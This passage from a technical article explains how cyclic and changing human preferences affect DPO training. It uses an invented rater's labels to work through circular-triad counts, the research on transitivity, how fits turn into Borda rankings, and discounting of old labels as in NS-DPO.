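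A loop can also be longer, such as A over B, B over C, C over D and D over A. If she judges every pair in the set, a longer loop always contains a circular triad. In this example, A, B and C form one if she picks C over A, and A, C and D form one if she picks A over C. Counting circular triads is therefore enough to tell whether any order fits all her choices, which is why she compared all 15 pairs for four of her prompts.

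### Counting circular triads

In 1940, Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith published a way to count circular triads from the number of comparisons each answer wins. In a consistent triad, one answer beats both of the others. In a circular triad, each answer wins once. An answer with w wins beats both of the others in w(w − 1)/2 triads, so adding this up over all the answers gives the number of consistent triads, and the rest are circular:

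circular triads = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − sum of w(w − 1)/2,

where n is the number of answers. For the prompt about mortgages, the invented rater's six answers won 4, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1 comparisons. The sum is 6 + 6 + 3 + 1 = 16, and six answers make 20 triads, so four are circular.

Kendall and Babington Smith's coefficient of consistence is one minus the ratio of this count to the largest possible count, which is (n³ − 4n)/24 for an even number of answers n and (n³ − n)/24 for an odd number. Six answers can form at most eight circular triads, so the mortgage prompt scores 1 − 4/8 = 0.5. Her other three prompts had two, one and no circular triads, for scores of 0.75, 0.88 and 1. Someone who tossed a coin for every choice would, on average, make a quarter of all triads circular and score 0.38.

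In total, seven of her 80 triads are circular. To see whether slips could have produced them, suppose she truly ranks three answers A, B, C and records the wrong choice on each pair with probability e, independently. There are two ways to get a circle:

- She gets the first two pairs right and reverses A against C, with probability (1 − e)²e.
- She reverses both A against B and B against C and gets the third pair right, with probability e²(1 − e).

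These add up to e(1 − e) × ((1 − e) + e), which equals e(1 − e). That is half the reversal rate of 2e(1 − e), so she can predict the number of circles from her repeated pairs without solving for e. Her reversal rate was 18%, and half of 18% of 80 is 7.2. Errors at the rate she showed on repeats are enough to explain all seven circles.

The actual count can be far from the prediction, because a single wrong label can create several circles at once. Her labels for the mortgage prompt put the six answers in a perfect order, except that the last answer beat the first, and that one label creates all four of the prompt's circles. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences*, object to counting circles for this reason. In an order of 102 items, reversing a pair two places apart creates one circle, but reversing the first and last items creates 100. With an error rate of 0.10,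 the standard deviation of the invented rater's total is about 3.7, so up to 14 circles would have been unremarkable. A count like hers could easily include a few real cycles that the total wouldn't reveal.

### When some pairs are harder than others

So far, every pair has had the same error rate. If the rates differ, with e1 and e2 for the neighbouring pairs (A against B and B against C) and e3 for the outer pair (A against C), the chance of a circle becomes

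(1 − e1)(1 − e2)e3 + e1e2(1 − e3).

The error rate on the outer pair makes a large difference.

| Error rate on neighbouring pairs | Error rate on the outer pair | Chance of a circle | Circles expected in 80 triads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 7.2 |
| 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 3.4 |
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 20 |

The second row uses her rates on close and clear pairs. It is probably the most realistic, since the best and worst of three answers should usually be the easiest to tell apart. If six answers have evenly spaced rewards and her choices follow Bradley-Terry with an overall reversal rate of 18%, she should expect about three circles in 80 triads. By my rough calculation, the chance of seven or more is then a little less than one in ten. Her seven circles are mildly surprising, but the single label on the mortgage prompt accounts for four of them.

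The third row describes a rater whose preferences are consistent but who produces as many circles as choosing by coin flip would. This could happen if neighbouring answers differ in one obvious respect, while the outer two differ in so many that she struggles to weigh them up. A high count therefore doesn't prove that her preferences are cyclic unless she also knows how reliable she is on the outer pairs, which she can't learn from 50 repeats spread over 50 different prompts.

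### Whether people have cyclic preferences at all

Most of the evidence comes from gambles, because people can choose between the same two gambles dozens of times. In 1969, the psychologist Amos Tversky used five gambles in which a slightly larger prize came with a slightly smaller chance of winning. He thought some people would ignore the small difference in chance between neighbouring gambles and take the larger prize, but would notice the difference between the two extremes and take the safer gamble. The rater's choices among mortgage answers had the same structure, with length in place of chance. Tversky had eight people choose from each of the ten pairs 20 times and reported that some people's majority choices formed a cycle.

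Regenwetter and colleagues were not convinced by Tversky's evidence of cyclic preferences. Tversky had picked his eight participants from 18 volunteers because a screening test suggested that they were prone to cycles. More basically, a person's majority choices can form a cycle even when the person has a consistent order at every moment, if that order changes between occasions. So they asked whether any mixture of consistent orders could have produced the choices. Every consistent order of A, B and C agrees with either one or two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". In a mixture of such orders, the probabilities of those three choices must therefore add up to between 1 and 2. This is called the triangle inequality.

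Six of Tversky's eight participants fell outside these limits, but only one did so by more than chance could explain. Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students and added two new sets of gambles. Only one student fell significantly outside the limits, on two of the three sets. Another student's choices on one set contained 49 circular triads out of 200, about as many as coin tosses would give, yet they fitted a mixture of consistent orders perfectly. Regenwetter and colleagues conclude that counting circular triads is misleading, but the result could equally mean that their own test is very lenient.

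Birnbaum (2011) made roughly that reply in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*. Suppose someone's choices form a cycle in one direction in 66 of 100 blocks of trials and in the opposite direction in the other 34. She is never consistent, yet the three probabilities are 0.66 each and add up to 1.98, so she passes. The test can also fail someone who is consistent. If her order is A, B, C and her error rates are those in the third row of the table, the probabilities are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, which add up to 2.1. Birnbaum instead looks at which choices a person makes together in the same block, with each pair repeated so that the error rates can differ.

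The two sides agreed more on the substance than this suggests. Birnbaum also saw "very little evidence" for the kind of cycle Tversky had claimed. In an earlier study of 327 people with gambles like Tversky's, he and a colleague had estimated that about 1% of preferences were truly cyclic. He suspected that the few real cases came from people treating two nearly equal chances as identical.

### Birnbaum's 30 sessions

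Birnbaum's 2021 experiment gave each person enough repeats to apply this remedy individually. It used gambles designed to produce cycles. One set of three paid out according to the colour of the marble:

| Gamble | Red | White | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | $15 | $15 | $3 |
| Y | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Z | $27 | $5 | $5 |

Gamble X pays more than Y for two of the three colours, Y pays more than Z for two, and Z pays more than X for two. A person who always picks the gamble that wins on more colours will therefore choose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, even if they choose carefully. The same could happen with three answers if one is the most accurate, another the briefest and the third the best in tone, and the rater picks whichever wins on more of these qualities.

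Twenty-two people judged four such sets in each of 30 sessions, with every pair appearing twice per session. For 20 of them, the most common pattern was a consistent order. But seven had cyclic preferences at least some of the time, beyond what their error rates could explain, and 14 changed their true preferences during the study. Overall, about 14% of the estimated true patterns were cycles.

The individual records are more persuasive than the average. One person gave the same circular pattern on two of the sets in 110 of 120 chances, but almost always chose in a consistent order on the other two. Another often reversed choices for 21 sessions, then chose in a perfect cycle on all four sets for the last eight. Random slips seem unlikely to produce such records. Three of the seven would have passed the triangle inequality. Still, Birnbaum accepts that the design may have created some of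 these preferences, since people saw hundreds of choices with the same unusual structure.

### Evidence from response times

In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) try another way to separate cycles from noise, using response times. Since close choices tend to be both slow and inconsistent, a cycle that comes from noise should contain at least one slow choice. Under their rule, a person's choices reveal a preference for one option over another if, for every time limit, she picks the first option within that limit at least as often as the second. They prove that this rule holds for any shape of noise, provided the noise averages zero and stronger preferences produce faster choices.

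Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the rule to data from two existing experiments with gambles, one with 60 people and the other with 30. Among the loops where the rule settled every preference, an average of 19% in the first experiment and 14% in the second were cyclic. They call this conclusive evidence that some preferences are cyclic.

I think that is too strong. The theorem assumes the choice frequencies and response times are known, but the experiments could only estimate them. In one of the cycles the paper works through, a participant picked the winning gamble 13, 18 and 12 times out of 20. A fair coin would land heads at least 12 times in 20 tosses about a quarter of the time, so one link in that cycle may not exist. The rule also helps little with the invented rater, because she judged most pairs only once and spends most of her recorded time reading.

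The most recent experiments suggest that cycles depend partly on how people look at the options. *Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (2026) reports three experiments, including a preregistered replication. People did choose inconsistently, even by the kind of test that Regenwetter and colleagues recommend, but they were much more consistent when the display made it easier to take in each option as a whole instead of comparing features one by one. Reading each answer from start to finish probably already encourages people to consider it as a whole. Skimming two answers side by side to compare their lengths and headings may lead to more cycles.

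It seems likely that some people have cyclic preferences on some sets of options, but that such preferences are uncommon unless someone has designed the options to produce them. For ordinary answers to ordinary questions, Birnbaum's 1% seems a better guess than his 14%, though neither figure comes from people reading text.

### What DPO learns from a cycle

Whatever the cause of a cycle, DPO has to fit it with rewards, which can't be cyclic. The simplest case is three labels: A over B, B over C and C over A. Before training, all the margins are zero, so each label has the same weight. Each answer is chosen in one pair and rejected in another, so it is pushed up and down equally. If all three pairs are in the same batch, these pushes cancel exactly and the model doesn't change.

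This holds for any feature the model might learn. If A has 300 words, B has 200 and C has 50, the chosen answer is 100 words longer when A is chosen over B, 150 words longer when B is chosen over C, and 250 words shorter when C is chosen over A. These differences add up to zero, as differences around a loop always do. If training on other pairs has already taught the model to favour long answers, the label for C over A contradicts that preference and gets more weight than the other two. Together, the three labels then pull the margins back towards zero.

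The result is the same with many labels if the preferences in the cycle are equally strong. Suppose the rater picks A over B, B over C and C over A with probability 0.9 each. Each answer wins 90% of the time against one rival and 10% against the other, so all three have the same overall win rate. The best-fitting margins are therefore zero, which means DPO treats each strong preference as a tie.

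An uneven cycle leaves something behind. Suppose the third probability is only 0.6. If the model can adjust the reward of each answer separately, and she judges all three pairs equally often, the best fit is this:

| Choice | Her choice probability | Probability under the DPO fit |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| B over C | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| C over A | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The fit gets the third choice backwards and turns two strong preferences into weak ones, but even a weak fitted preference can change the model a great deal. A's reward is only 0.42 higher than B's, yet with beta at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of A against B by exp(0.42/0.1), or about 65. If the reference model was equally likely to write any of the three, the trained model writes A about 98% of the time, even though the rater prefers C to A in 60% of comparisons.

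Cycles created by slips have a more welcome effect. If the invented rater's 15 labels on the mortgage prompt had followed a perfect order, the best-fitting margins would all have been infinite. The reversed label, which puts the last answer above the first, makes them finite. The best fit still gives the first answer a 95% chance of beating the last, because the other 14 labels outweigh the reversed one. The slip does its damage at the top of the order, where the first and second answers now have exactly the same reward, although she picked the first over the second.

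### Why the fit follows average win rates

Those two answers tie because each won four comparisons. When a person judges every pair equally often, DPO ranks the answers by their average chance of winning. This result comes from setting the gradient of the loss to zero.

Write P(i, j) for the probability that she picks answer i over answer j, and r(i) for the reward of answer i. The average loss on that pair is

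−P(i, j) log sigma(r(i) − r(j)) − (1 − P(i, j)) log sigma(r(j) − r(i)).

If r(i) rises slightly, this loss changes at the rate sigma(r(i) − r(j)) − P(i, j), which is the fitted probability minus the real one. At the minimum, these differences must add up to zero over all the rivals of i:

sum over j of sigma(r(i) − r(j)) = sum over j of P(i, j).

The fit may therefore get every comparison wrong, but it gives each answer the right total number of wins. In the uneven cycle, A wins 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3 comparisons on average, and the fit gives it 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3.

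The equation also determines how the rewards order the answers. Comparing each answer with itself adds 0.5 to both sides, so the equation still holds. Every answer is then compared with the same set of answers, so the left-hand side is larger for an answer with a higher reward, and the right-hand side must be larger too. The rewards therefore rank the answers by average win rate. This ranking is called the Borda count, after an eighteenth-century voting method.

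In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) state the general result that, with unlimited data, DPO's implied rewards rank answers by their chance of beating an answer drawn from the same source as the training data. They study a population of users with different tastes, but the argument above uses only the choice probabilities, so it applies equally to one person whose choices are cyclic. They also note that identity preference optimization (IPO), another way of training directly on preferences, targets the same quantity, so switching to it wouldn't recover the cycle.

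The phrase "drawn from the same source" matters when choices are cyclic. Suppose A, B and C now stand for long, medium and short mortgage answers, with the same uneven cycle between them. Their average win rates depend on how often the reference model writes each kind.

| Kind of answer | Win rate if all three are equally common | Win rate if half the answers are short |
|---|---|---|
| A, long | 0.60 | 0.55 |
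| B, medium | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| C, short | 0.40 | 0.43 |

B moves into first place once short answers make up more than 44% of the total, because it beats them so often. The rater's preferences haven't changed, and collecting more labels doesn't prevent the switch. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two types of user in which raising one answer's share from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. This can't happen with a single rater who fits Bradley-Terry, because an answer with a higher reward has a better chance against every rival, common or rare.

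### Splitting choices into a consistent and a cyclic part

A Hodge decomposition splits a set of choices into a part that comes from scores and a part that is purely cyclic. The size of the cyclic part measures how much of the set DPO has to throw away.

Start with how far each probability is above or below 0.5. In the uneven cycle, the three numbers are 0.4 for A over B, 0.4 for B over C and 0.1 for C over A. Differences between scores would add up to zero around the loop, but these add up to 0.9. Taking a third of that, 0.3, from each leaves 0.1, 0.1 and −0.2, which do add up to zero. So

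(0.4, 0.4, 0.1) = (0.1, 0.1, −0.2) + (0.3, 0.3, 0.3).

The first part on the right is the consistent one. It corresponds to scores of 0.1 for A, 0 for B and −0.1 for C, which are the average win rates of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 minus 0.5. Adding 0.5 back to the consistent part gives probabilities of 0.60, 0.60 and 0.30, almost exactly what DPO learns. They differ slightly because Bradley-Terry applies the logistic function to reward differences, but the effect is small when the rewards are close. The second part is the pure cycle, which DPO can't represent at all.

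The squares of the consistent and cyclic parts add up to the square of the whole, so they can be used to measure each part's share. Here the total is 0.33, of which 0.06 is consistent and 0.27 is cyclic. DPO keeps only the consistent part, so it loses 82% of the structure in these choices.

With more answers, the scores are still the average win rates, and whatever the scores don't explain is cyclic. If some pairs are missing, the cyclic part can include loops of four or more answers that no triad accounts for. The split is less informative when each pair has only one label. The numbers are then all +0.5 or −0.5, and no scores can make every difference equal to 0.5, so even a perfectly consistent order leaves a large cyclic part. For the invented rater, who judged each of these pairs once, counting circular triads is the better measure.

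### Accepting the average

The easiest option is to train on all the labels and accept the ranking by average win rate. This seems reasonable for her data, because most of her seven circles probably come from slips or close calls, which averaging handles well. If she deleted every label in a circle, she would lose nine of the 15 labels on the mortgage prompt, even though eight of those nine fit the order.

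The average is a worse choice when a cycle is real and strong. If the cycle is even, training leaves the model where it was. Otherwise, training moves it firmly toward one answer that the rater would often swap for another, and the answer may depend on which responses the reference model generated.

### Asking again

She can check whether a circular triad is a real cycle by judging its three pairs again, blind and with the sides swapped. If her error rate is 0.10 on every pair, a real cycle will reappear in the same direction 73% of the time. A cycle caused by errors will do so only 7% of the time, because she would have to repeat the same errors.

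The chance that a circular triad is a real cycle depends on how common real cycles are. If they make up 1% of triads, the chance is about 8% when she first sees the circular triad and 45% if it recurs. If they make up 14%, as in Birnbaum's 30-session experiment, the chances are 57% and 93%. Her own count fits 1% better than 14%, because she saw seven circular triads and should have seen about 14 if 14% of triads were real cycles and her error rate were the same.

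On the mortgage prompt, she can start by comparing again the one pair that causes all four circles. If she now picks the first answer over the last, the earlier label was probably a slip or a close call. If she picks the last answer again, she should think about why. She may have judged this pair by length and the others by detail, in which case it would help to look at all the answers together and pick the one she would want to receive, because the model has to write a single answer and this choice tells her more directly which one it should be.

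She could also look beyond the four prompts for pairs worth judging again. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, train several models to predict the same person's or group's preferences and treat disagreement among them as a sign that the prediction may be wrong. In their experiments, where a synthetic judge stood in for people, disagreement was an informative guide to errors. They ignore near-ties, where a wrong prediction hardly matters and may just be noise. They acknowledge that the models may all make the same mistake. If they are all Bradley-Terry models, a cycle will lead to such a shared mistake, because none of them can represent it.

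### Using a model that can represent cycles

A general preference model takes a prompt and two answers and returns the probability that the first is preferred, without assigning each answer its own reward. Formenti and colleagues define preference models this broadly. They argue that the probability should represent how likely a single decision maker is to prefer the first answer, which suits a model of one rater. The definition allows the probabilities to form a cycle.

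One simple version gives each answer two numbers, a and b, in place of a single reward, and replaces the reward difference between answers 1 and 2 with

a1 × b2 − b1 × a2.

Swapping the answers changes only the sign. If the three pairs of numbers, drawn as arrows from the centre of a circle, are evenly spaced around it, each answer beats the next one round by the same amount. DPO would have turned this even cycle into three ties.

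A more general model needs more labels. For six answers, Bradley-Terry estimates five reward differences, while a fully general model estimates 15 separate probabilities. The rater has only 15 labels for each of her four prompts, so a fully general model could reproduce all of them, including her mistakes. To estimate each probability with a standard error of 0.1, she might need as many as 25 judgments per pair, or 375 per prompt. A model that shares what it learns across prompts would need fewer, but it would still have to learn what a cycle looks like from those 60 comparisons, since her other 250 pairs contain no cycles.

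A general preference model also doesn't determine which answer to write. In a cycle, every answer loses to another, so there is no best answer to train towards. Formenti and colleagues describe a line of work called Nash learning from human feedback, which treats the problem as a game in which two language models each write an answer and the one the preference model favours wins. In the uneven cycle, ignoring the pull towards the reference model, the solution is to write A 44% of the time, B 11% and C 44%. No other answer beats this mixture more than half the time.

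The mixture isn't much of an improvement for one rater. DPO almost always gives A, which loses to C in 60% of comparisons. The mixture lowers the worst-case loss rate to 50%, but it gives her a long answer on some days and a short one on others for no reason she can see. Seven of her 80 triads are cyclic, and four of those come from one label, so she would do better to judge that pair again and keep the simpler DPO model.

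## Moods and changes of preference between sessions

The invented rater saw 50 pairs twice in one sitting and reversed her choice on nine of them (18%). She judged 40 of those pairs again at least two sittings later and reversed her first choice on 14 (35%). Slips and close calls should be about as common on a later day as within one sitting, so they probably explain only about half of the later reversals. The rest suggest that some of her preferences had changed.

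To estimate how many, suppose that she came to prefer the other answer on a share c of the pairs, and that her error rate stayed the same. On an unchanged pair, her two choices differ 18% of the time, as they do within a sitting. On a changed pair, they differ unless exactly one of them is an error. That happens 18% of the time, so changed pairs show a reversal 82% of the time. Overall,

later reversal rate = 0.18(1 − c) + 0.82c = 0.18 + 0.64c.

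With a later reversal rate of 0.35, c is 0.17/0.64, or about 0.27.

This estimate is very imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from zero to about 0.5, and even if no preference had changed, a gap at least as large as the one between 18% and 35% would occur about one time in 15. With the memory-corrected reversal rate of 22% within a sitting, c falls to 0.23. The same formula gives only 0.06 for Birnbaum's 30-session experiment with gambles.

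With three judgments on each of the 40 pairs, she can start to see which preferences changed. On 33 pairs she picked the same answer twice in the first sitting, and on ten of these she later picked the other answer. If c is 0.27, about three-quarters of the ten are real changes. A second judgment in the later sitting would settle most of the doubtful cases, because she would rarely make the same error twice.

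The formula can't distinguish a lasting change from a mood. Suppose she has two equally common moods and is in one of them at random at each sitting. She would make only half of her later repeats in a different mood from the first judgment, so a c of 0.27 would mean that her choices differ between the two moods on about 54% of pairs.

### Whether reversals grow with the gap

If a person's preferences drift, her choices should be more similar in sessions close together than in sessions far apart, but if her moods come and go at random, the time between sessions shouldn't matter. *A statistical test of independence in choice data with small samples* (Birnbaum, 2012) describes two tests based on this reasoning, for someone who makes the same set of choices in many rounds.

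Both tests start by counting the reversals between every two rounds. If each choice has a fixed probability and doesn't depend on the other choices, it makes no difference which round an answer came from. Shuffling each question's answers among the rounds thousands of times therefore gives the counts expected by chance. The first test compares the variance of the real counts with the variance after shuffling. If someone switches between two sets of preferences, some pairs of rounds will nearly match and others will be nearly opposite, so the variance will be large. The second test measures the correlation between the number of reversals and the gap between rounds, which should be positive if preferences drift.

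Birnbaum applied both tests to the 18 students who had chosen between gambles for Regenwetter and colleagues. Eight failed at least one test, where chance alone would produce about two. One student's first few rounds resembled each other but not the later ones, and none of 100,000 shuffles produced as large a variance.

Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013) objected in *Reply* that the tests have unknown error rates and that a student who failed with one set of gambles often passed with another. They also found that the same data passed an older test of independence. Birnbaum answered that 20 rounds are too few to expect every test to detect a change. Across three sets of gambles, 29 of 108 tests were significant at the 5% level, where chance would give about five, and 42 of 54 correlations were positive. Birnbaum's argument seems stronger.

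His most striking evidence is that, in experiments with 136 people, 18 reversed all 20 of their choices between one block of trials and another at least once. Random variation around fixed probabilities would almost never do that. It is much more plausible that these people had changed how they weighed prizes against the chances of winning them, because one such change can reverse many choices together.

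Evidence from choices outside gambling is weaker. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, people made 60 choices per session about which of two patients should receive a kidney, and the researchers fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session. Models of the same person agreed less when the sessions were further apart, but the correlation was only −0.12. Noise could make the models disagree, but a constant amount of noise wouldn't make them disagree more after a longer gap.

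The invented rater can't run Birnbaum's tests in full, because she judged no pair in more than two sittings. She can still group her later repeats by how long each pair took to return. Suppose she reversed six of the 22 pairs that returned after two or three sittings (27%) and eight of the 18 that returned after longer (44%). Drift would produce this pattern, but a difference that large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time.

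The direction of her reversals may be more informative. Suppose 11 of the 14 went from the longer answer to the shorter one. Slips and passing moods should, on average, cause equal numbers of reversals in each direction. If both directions are equally likely and the reversals are independent, a split at least this uneven has about a 6% chance. The reversals may not be independent, because one hurried sitting near the end could produce most of them. She should check whether the 11 come from several sittings before concluding that her taste has moved towards short answers.

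### What DPO learns when nobody records the mood

In the earlier example of the message about the cancelled train, she picks the warm draft over the brisk one with probability 0.95 when she is relaxed and 0.20 when she is harried. If the two moods are equally common and she judges many such pairs, she picks the warm draft (0.95 + 0.20)/2 = 57.5% of the time. DPO fits this with a margin of log(0.575/0.425), about 0.30.

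That margin does not match her preference in either mood. Her reward difference is 2.94 in favour of the warm draft when she is relaxed and 1.39 in favour of the brisk one when she is harried. As with the uneven cycle, even a small margin changes the model a great deal. With beta at 0.1 and a reference model equally likely to write either draft, the trained model writes the warm one about 95% of the time, including on days when she would usually choose the brisk one.

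Her mood is an example of hidden context, which means anything that affects a choice but is missing from the training data. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell developed the idea for data pooled from many raters. Shirali and colleagues, who build on their results, divide a population into types of user, each with its own rewards, and average the choice probabilities over the types. The same algebra applies if the types are one rater's moods. Her labels then have the same distribution as labels from a population in which each type is as common as the corresponding mood.

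Shirali and colleagues prove that a mixture of Bradley-Terry choosers generally isn't a Bradley-Terry chooser, and that choices not labelled by chooser don't determine the average reward. For the two drafts, her average reward difference is (2.94 − 1.39)/2, or 0.78, well above the 0.30 that DPO learns. But if she had picked the warm draft with probability 0.65 in one mood and 0.50 in the other, it would also have won 57.5% of the time, and the average difference would have been only 0.31. More choices recorded without her mood can't distinguish these cases.

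Labels can recover her average reward difference between the two drafts if the mood behind each label is known. If she judges each pair once in each mood, both choices favour the warm draft with probability 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19, and both favour the brisk one with probability 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04. The logarithm of 0.19/0.04 is 1.56, twice the average reward difference, because multiplying the odds from the two moods adds their reward differences. Shirali and colleagues give a training loss with this property, but it uses only the pairs on which every type, here each mood, agrees. For these drafts, she would discard 77% of the pairs she had judged twice. Shirali and colleagues also prove that no loss of this kind can use the discarded pairs and still guarantee recovery of the average.

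DPO can also favour a compromise that suits her in few moods. In another of their examples, one type of user strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. Short and long summaries have a higher average reward than medium ones, but DPO ranks medium ones first. Medium summaries lead by only about 0.01, which is practically a tie. Still, a rater who wants a full explanation on some days and two lines on others could end up with a model that has learned no preference about length.

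Moods can also produce the kind of cycle that Regenwetter and colleagues warned about, in which the order is consistent in every round. Birnbaum gives an example with 100 rounds of choices:

| Order of preference | Rounds |
|---|---|
| A, then B, then C | 33 |
| C, then A, then B | 33 |
| B, then C, then A | 34 |

The invented rater prefers A to B in 66 rounds, B to C in 67 and C to A in 67, so DPO fits margins close to zero. If she had judged the three pairs in separate sittings, with her mood drawn afresh each time, her choices would have formed a circular triad about a third of the time. But she judged all the pairs for a prompt in one sitting, so changes of mood are unlikely to have caused her seven circular triads.

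### Giving older labels less weight

If a rater's taste has changed permanently, her early labels reflect her old preferences. The simplest remedy is to give older labels less weight. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version of DPO that does this, called non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO).

They start by letting the reward depend on time. The probability of a choice made at time t is then sigma(r(first, t) − r(second, t)), so the same pair can have a different p in January and in June. They don't assume any particular form of change. Instead, they choose the present as the target and train on old labels as approximate evidence about it. The step from rewards to margins works as in ordinary DPO, since the reference model stays fixed, and the loss for each label becomes

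loss = −gamma^age × log sigma(margin).

The method weights each label by gamma, a number between 0 and 1, raised to the power of the label's age. Age is the number of time steps between the label and the most recent ones. With gamma at 0.95, a label ten steps old has 60% of the weight of a new one. As gamma approaches 1, the method becomes plain DPO.

Choosing gamma involves a trade-off. A low value protects the model from outdated preferences but leaves fewer useful labels, so noise in the recent ones matters more. Son and colleagues prove a bound that reflects both effects. They assume that rewards are weighted sums of d known features, that the reference model's answers cover those features, that every time step has some labels, and that the total change in the weights stays below a known limit B. With n labels and the right gamma, the reward lost by using the trained model instead of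 the best one for current preferences is then at most proportional to

d × sqrt(B) / n^(1/4),

apart from logarithmic factors. Halving this bound takes 16 times as many labels. When preferences are fixed and labels have no added noise, standard bounds shrink with the square root of n, so four times as many are enough. The right gamma is 1 − sqrt(B/(dT)), where T is the number of time steps, which means that faster change calls for heavier discounting. A rater has no way to know B in advance, so the formula gives her a direction more than a setting.

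Son and colleagues first tested NS-DPO on artificial choices whose underlying weights shifted during the middle third of 100 time steps. It predicted the final preferences better than plain DPO and did well for any gamma between 0.5 and 0.97. A version that dropped old labels reached similar accuracy but took longer to train and depended more on the choice of cut-off.

Experiments with NS-DPO on Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, simulated three kinds of change. In the first, survey opinions moved gradually from those of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. NS-DPO ranked more than 60% of held-out pairs correctly, against about 55% for plain DPO. In the second, one reward model supplied the early labels and another the later ones. In the third, the labels first favoured helpful answers and then safe ones. When the change came late and affected most of the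 labels, NS-DPO led by as much as 20 percentage points. It had no clear advantage when the two sets of preferences disagreed on 70% of the labels or fewer, and it matched plain DPO when nothing changed.

These results show that discounting works when preferences change once, in one direction, and the model is tested after the change. None of the experiments used a real person's changing choices or included a preference that later returned. For the change from helpful to safe, the researchers also calculated gamma from the date of the change, and a rater would have to guess that date. They suggest using NS-DPO even when nobody knows whether preferences have changed, because it did no harm when they hadn't. This suggestion is more convincing for datasets like theirs, with 10,000 or more labels, than for one with 400.

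The table shows how discounting would affect the invented rater's labels in two cases. In both, she picks the short answer with probability 0.2 in some sittings and 0.8 in others. In the first case, she changes for good after the fifth of her eight sittings. In the second, she alternates between two moods and favors short answers at the eighth sitting. The second column gives the number of equally weighted judgments that would be as precise as her 400 discounted ones.

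| Gamma per sitting | Effective judgments | Weighted share for short answers, lasting change | Weighted share for short answers, alternating mood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain DPO) | 400 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 321 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 149 | 0.73 | 0.60 |

After a lasting change, plain DPO learns the wrong preference because five of the eight sittings came before the change. A gamma of 0.8 is just enough to correct the direction. A gamma of 0.5 brings the share close to her current 0.8, but loses the use of more than half her data.

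Discounting older labels makes things worse when the labeller's mood alternates. Short answers gain a lead only because of when she stopped labelling. If she had stopped one sitting earlier, the share for short answers with gamma at 0.5 would have been 0.40, and the model would have learned to prefer long ones. The labels from the other mood are not out of date, since she will be in that mood again next week.

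Later work on discounting has mostly moved to a different timescale. *Overcoming State Inertia* (2025) describes DZ-TiDPO, which varies the strength of DPO's constraint during a conversation so that the model can adapt when a user changes her mind between messages. The paper describes it as the first method to build temporal decay into preference optimization, although NS-DPO had already done so for changes across a dataset. Neither method can distinguish a mood that recurs from a lasting change in preference.

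### Choosing which preference to train towards

Even if the rater knew exactly how her preferences had varied, she would still have to decide which of them the model should follow, and she couldn't settle that with statistics.

The default target is her average preference, because plain DPO on all her labels trains the model towards something like it. This is reasonable if her moods differ only a little, or if she can't predict which mood she will be in when she uses the model. But averaging her choices can give a different result from averaging her reward differences. Suppose she picks the warm draft over the brisk one with probability 0.8 in two-thirds of her sittings, and with probability 0.02 in the rest. She picks the warm draft 54% of the time overall, so DPO favours it. Her average reward difference, however, is 0.37 in favour of the brisk draft, because she rejects the warm one almost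 every time in the remaining third. Someone who cares about avoiding bad answers might prefer to average reward differences. That assumes a consistent choice reflects a strong feeling, which may not be true of a person who is decisive about trivial things when she is in a hurry.

There is a good case for following her latest preference, since she will be using the model from now on. Son and colleagues do this, while acknowledging that a model trained once will always serve future users according to their past preferences. But she may also have been most tired when she gave her latest labels. *Moral Change or Noise?* found that about half of the participants came to rely on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. They may have been worn out and begun to take shortcuts, in which case their earlier choices are the better guide, or they may have worked out what mattered to them,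 in which case the later choices are better. The paper concludes that choices alone seldom show which explanation fits a particular person, and that researchers need to ask people for their reasons.

The rater is better placed than most researchers to find out why her choices changed. She could go back to the ten pairs where her preference seems to have changed, reread both answers without seeing her old choices, and write down which one she would want to receive and why. If she writes that she used to like long answers until she noticed she never finished them, the change is probably worth following. If she can't give a reason, the change is more likely to have come from a mood or a close call.

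When people reflect on a choice, though, they may endorse the answer they think they ought to like, such as a thorough one they will only skim. The rater's hurried choices might then be a more accurate record of what she uses.

She can avoid part of this dilemma by adding context to the prompts. Before each sitting, she writes down one word for her mood, such as "relaxed" or "hurried", and later adds it to every prompt from that sitting. She should choose the word before seeing any answers, because otherwise she might pick a mood that justifies her choices. DPO can then learn a margin of 2.94 for the warm draft after one word and −1.39 after the other, instead of 0.30 for both. When she uses the trained model, she adds the word that fits her mood.

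Son and colleagues added the time step to the prompt, which is similar to recording a mood, and it hardly improved on plain DPO. This may be only weak evidence against recording moods, because their tests used a time step that was absent from the training data, whereas a recurring mood appears there many times. A word like "hurried" also already has a meaning to a language model, unlike "step 101".

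Recording her mood leaves only about half of the 310 pairs for each mood, although the model can still learn what her moods have in common from all of them. It won't help with a lasting change, because she can't go back to the preferences she had in January. If her moods differ only in how long an answer she wants, she could ask for a short one when she wants it.

Heavy discounting looks premature for the invented rater, because her estimate of c is compatible with no change and a gamma of 0.5 would reduce her effective data by more than half. She would do better to weight all the sittings equally, note her mood at each one, and judge the ten doubtful pairs again in a few weeks. If she still prefers the newer answer on most of them, whatever her mood that day, she will have a reason to discount the old labels.

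## Choosing the loss: plain, conservative and robust DPO

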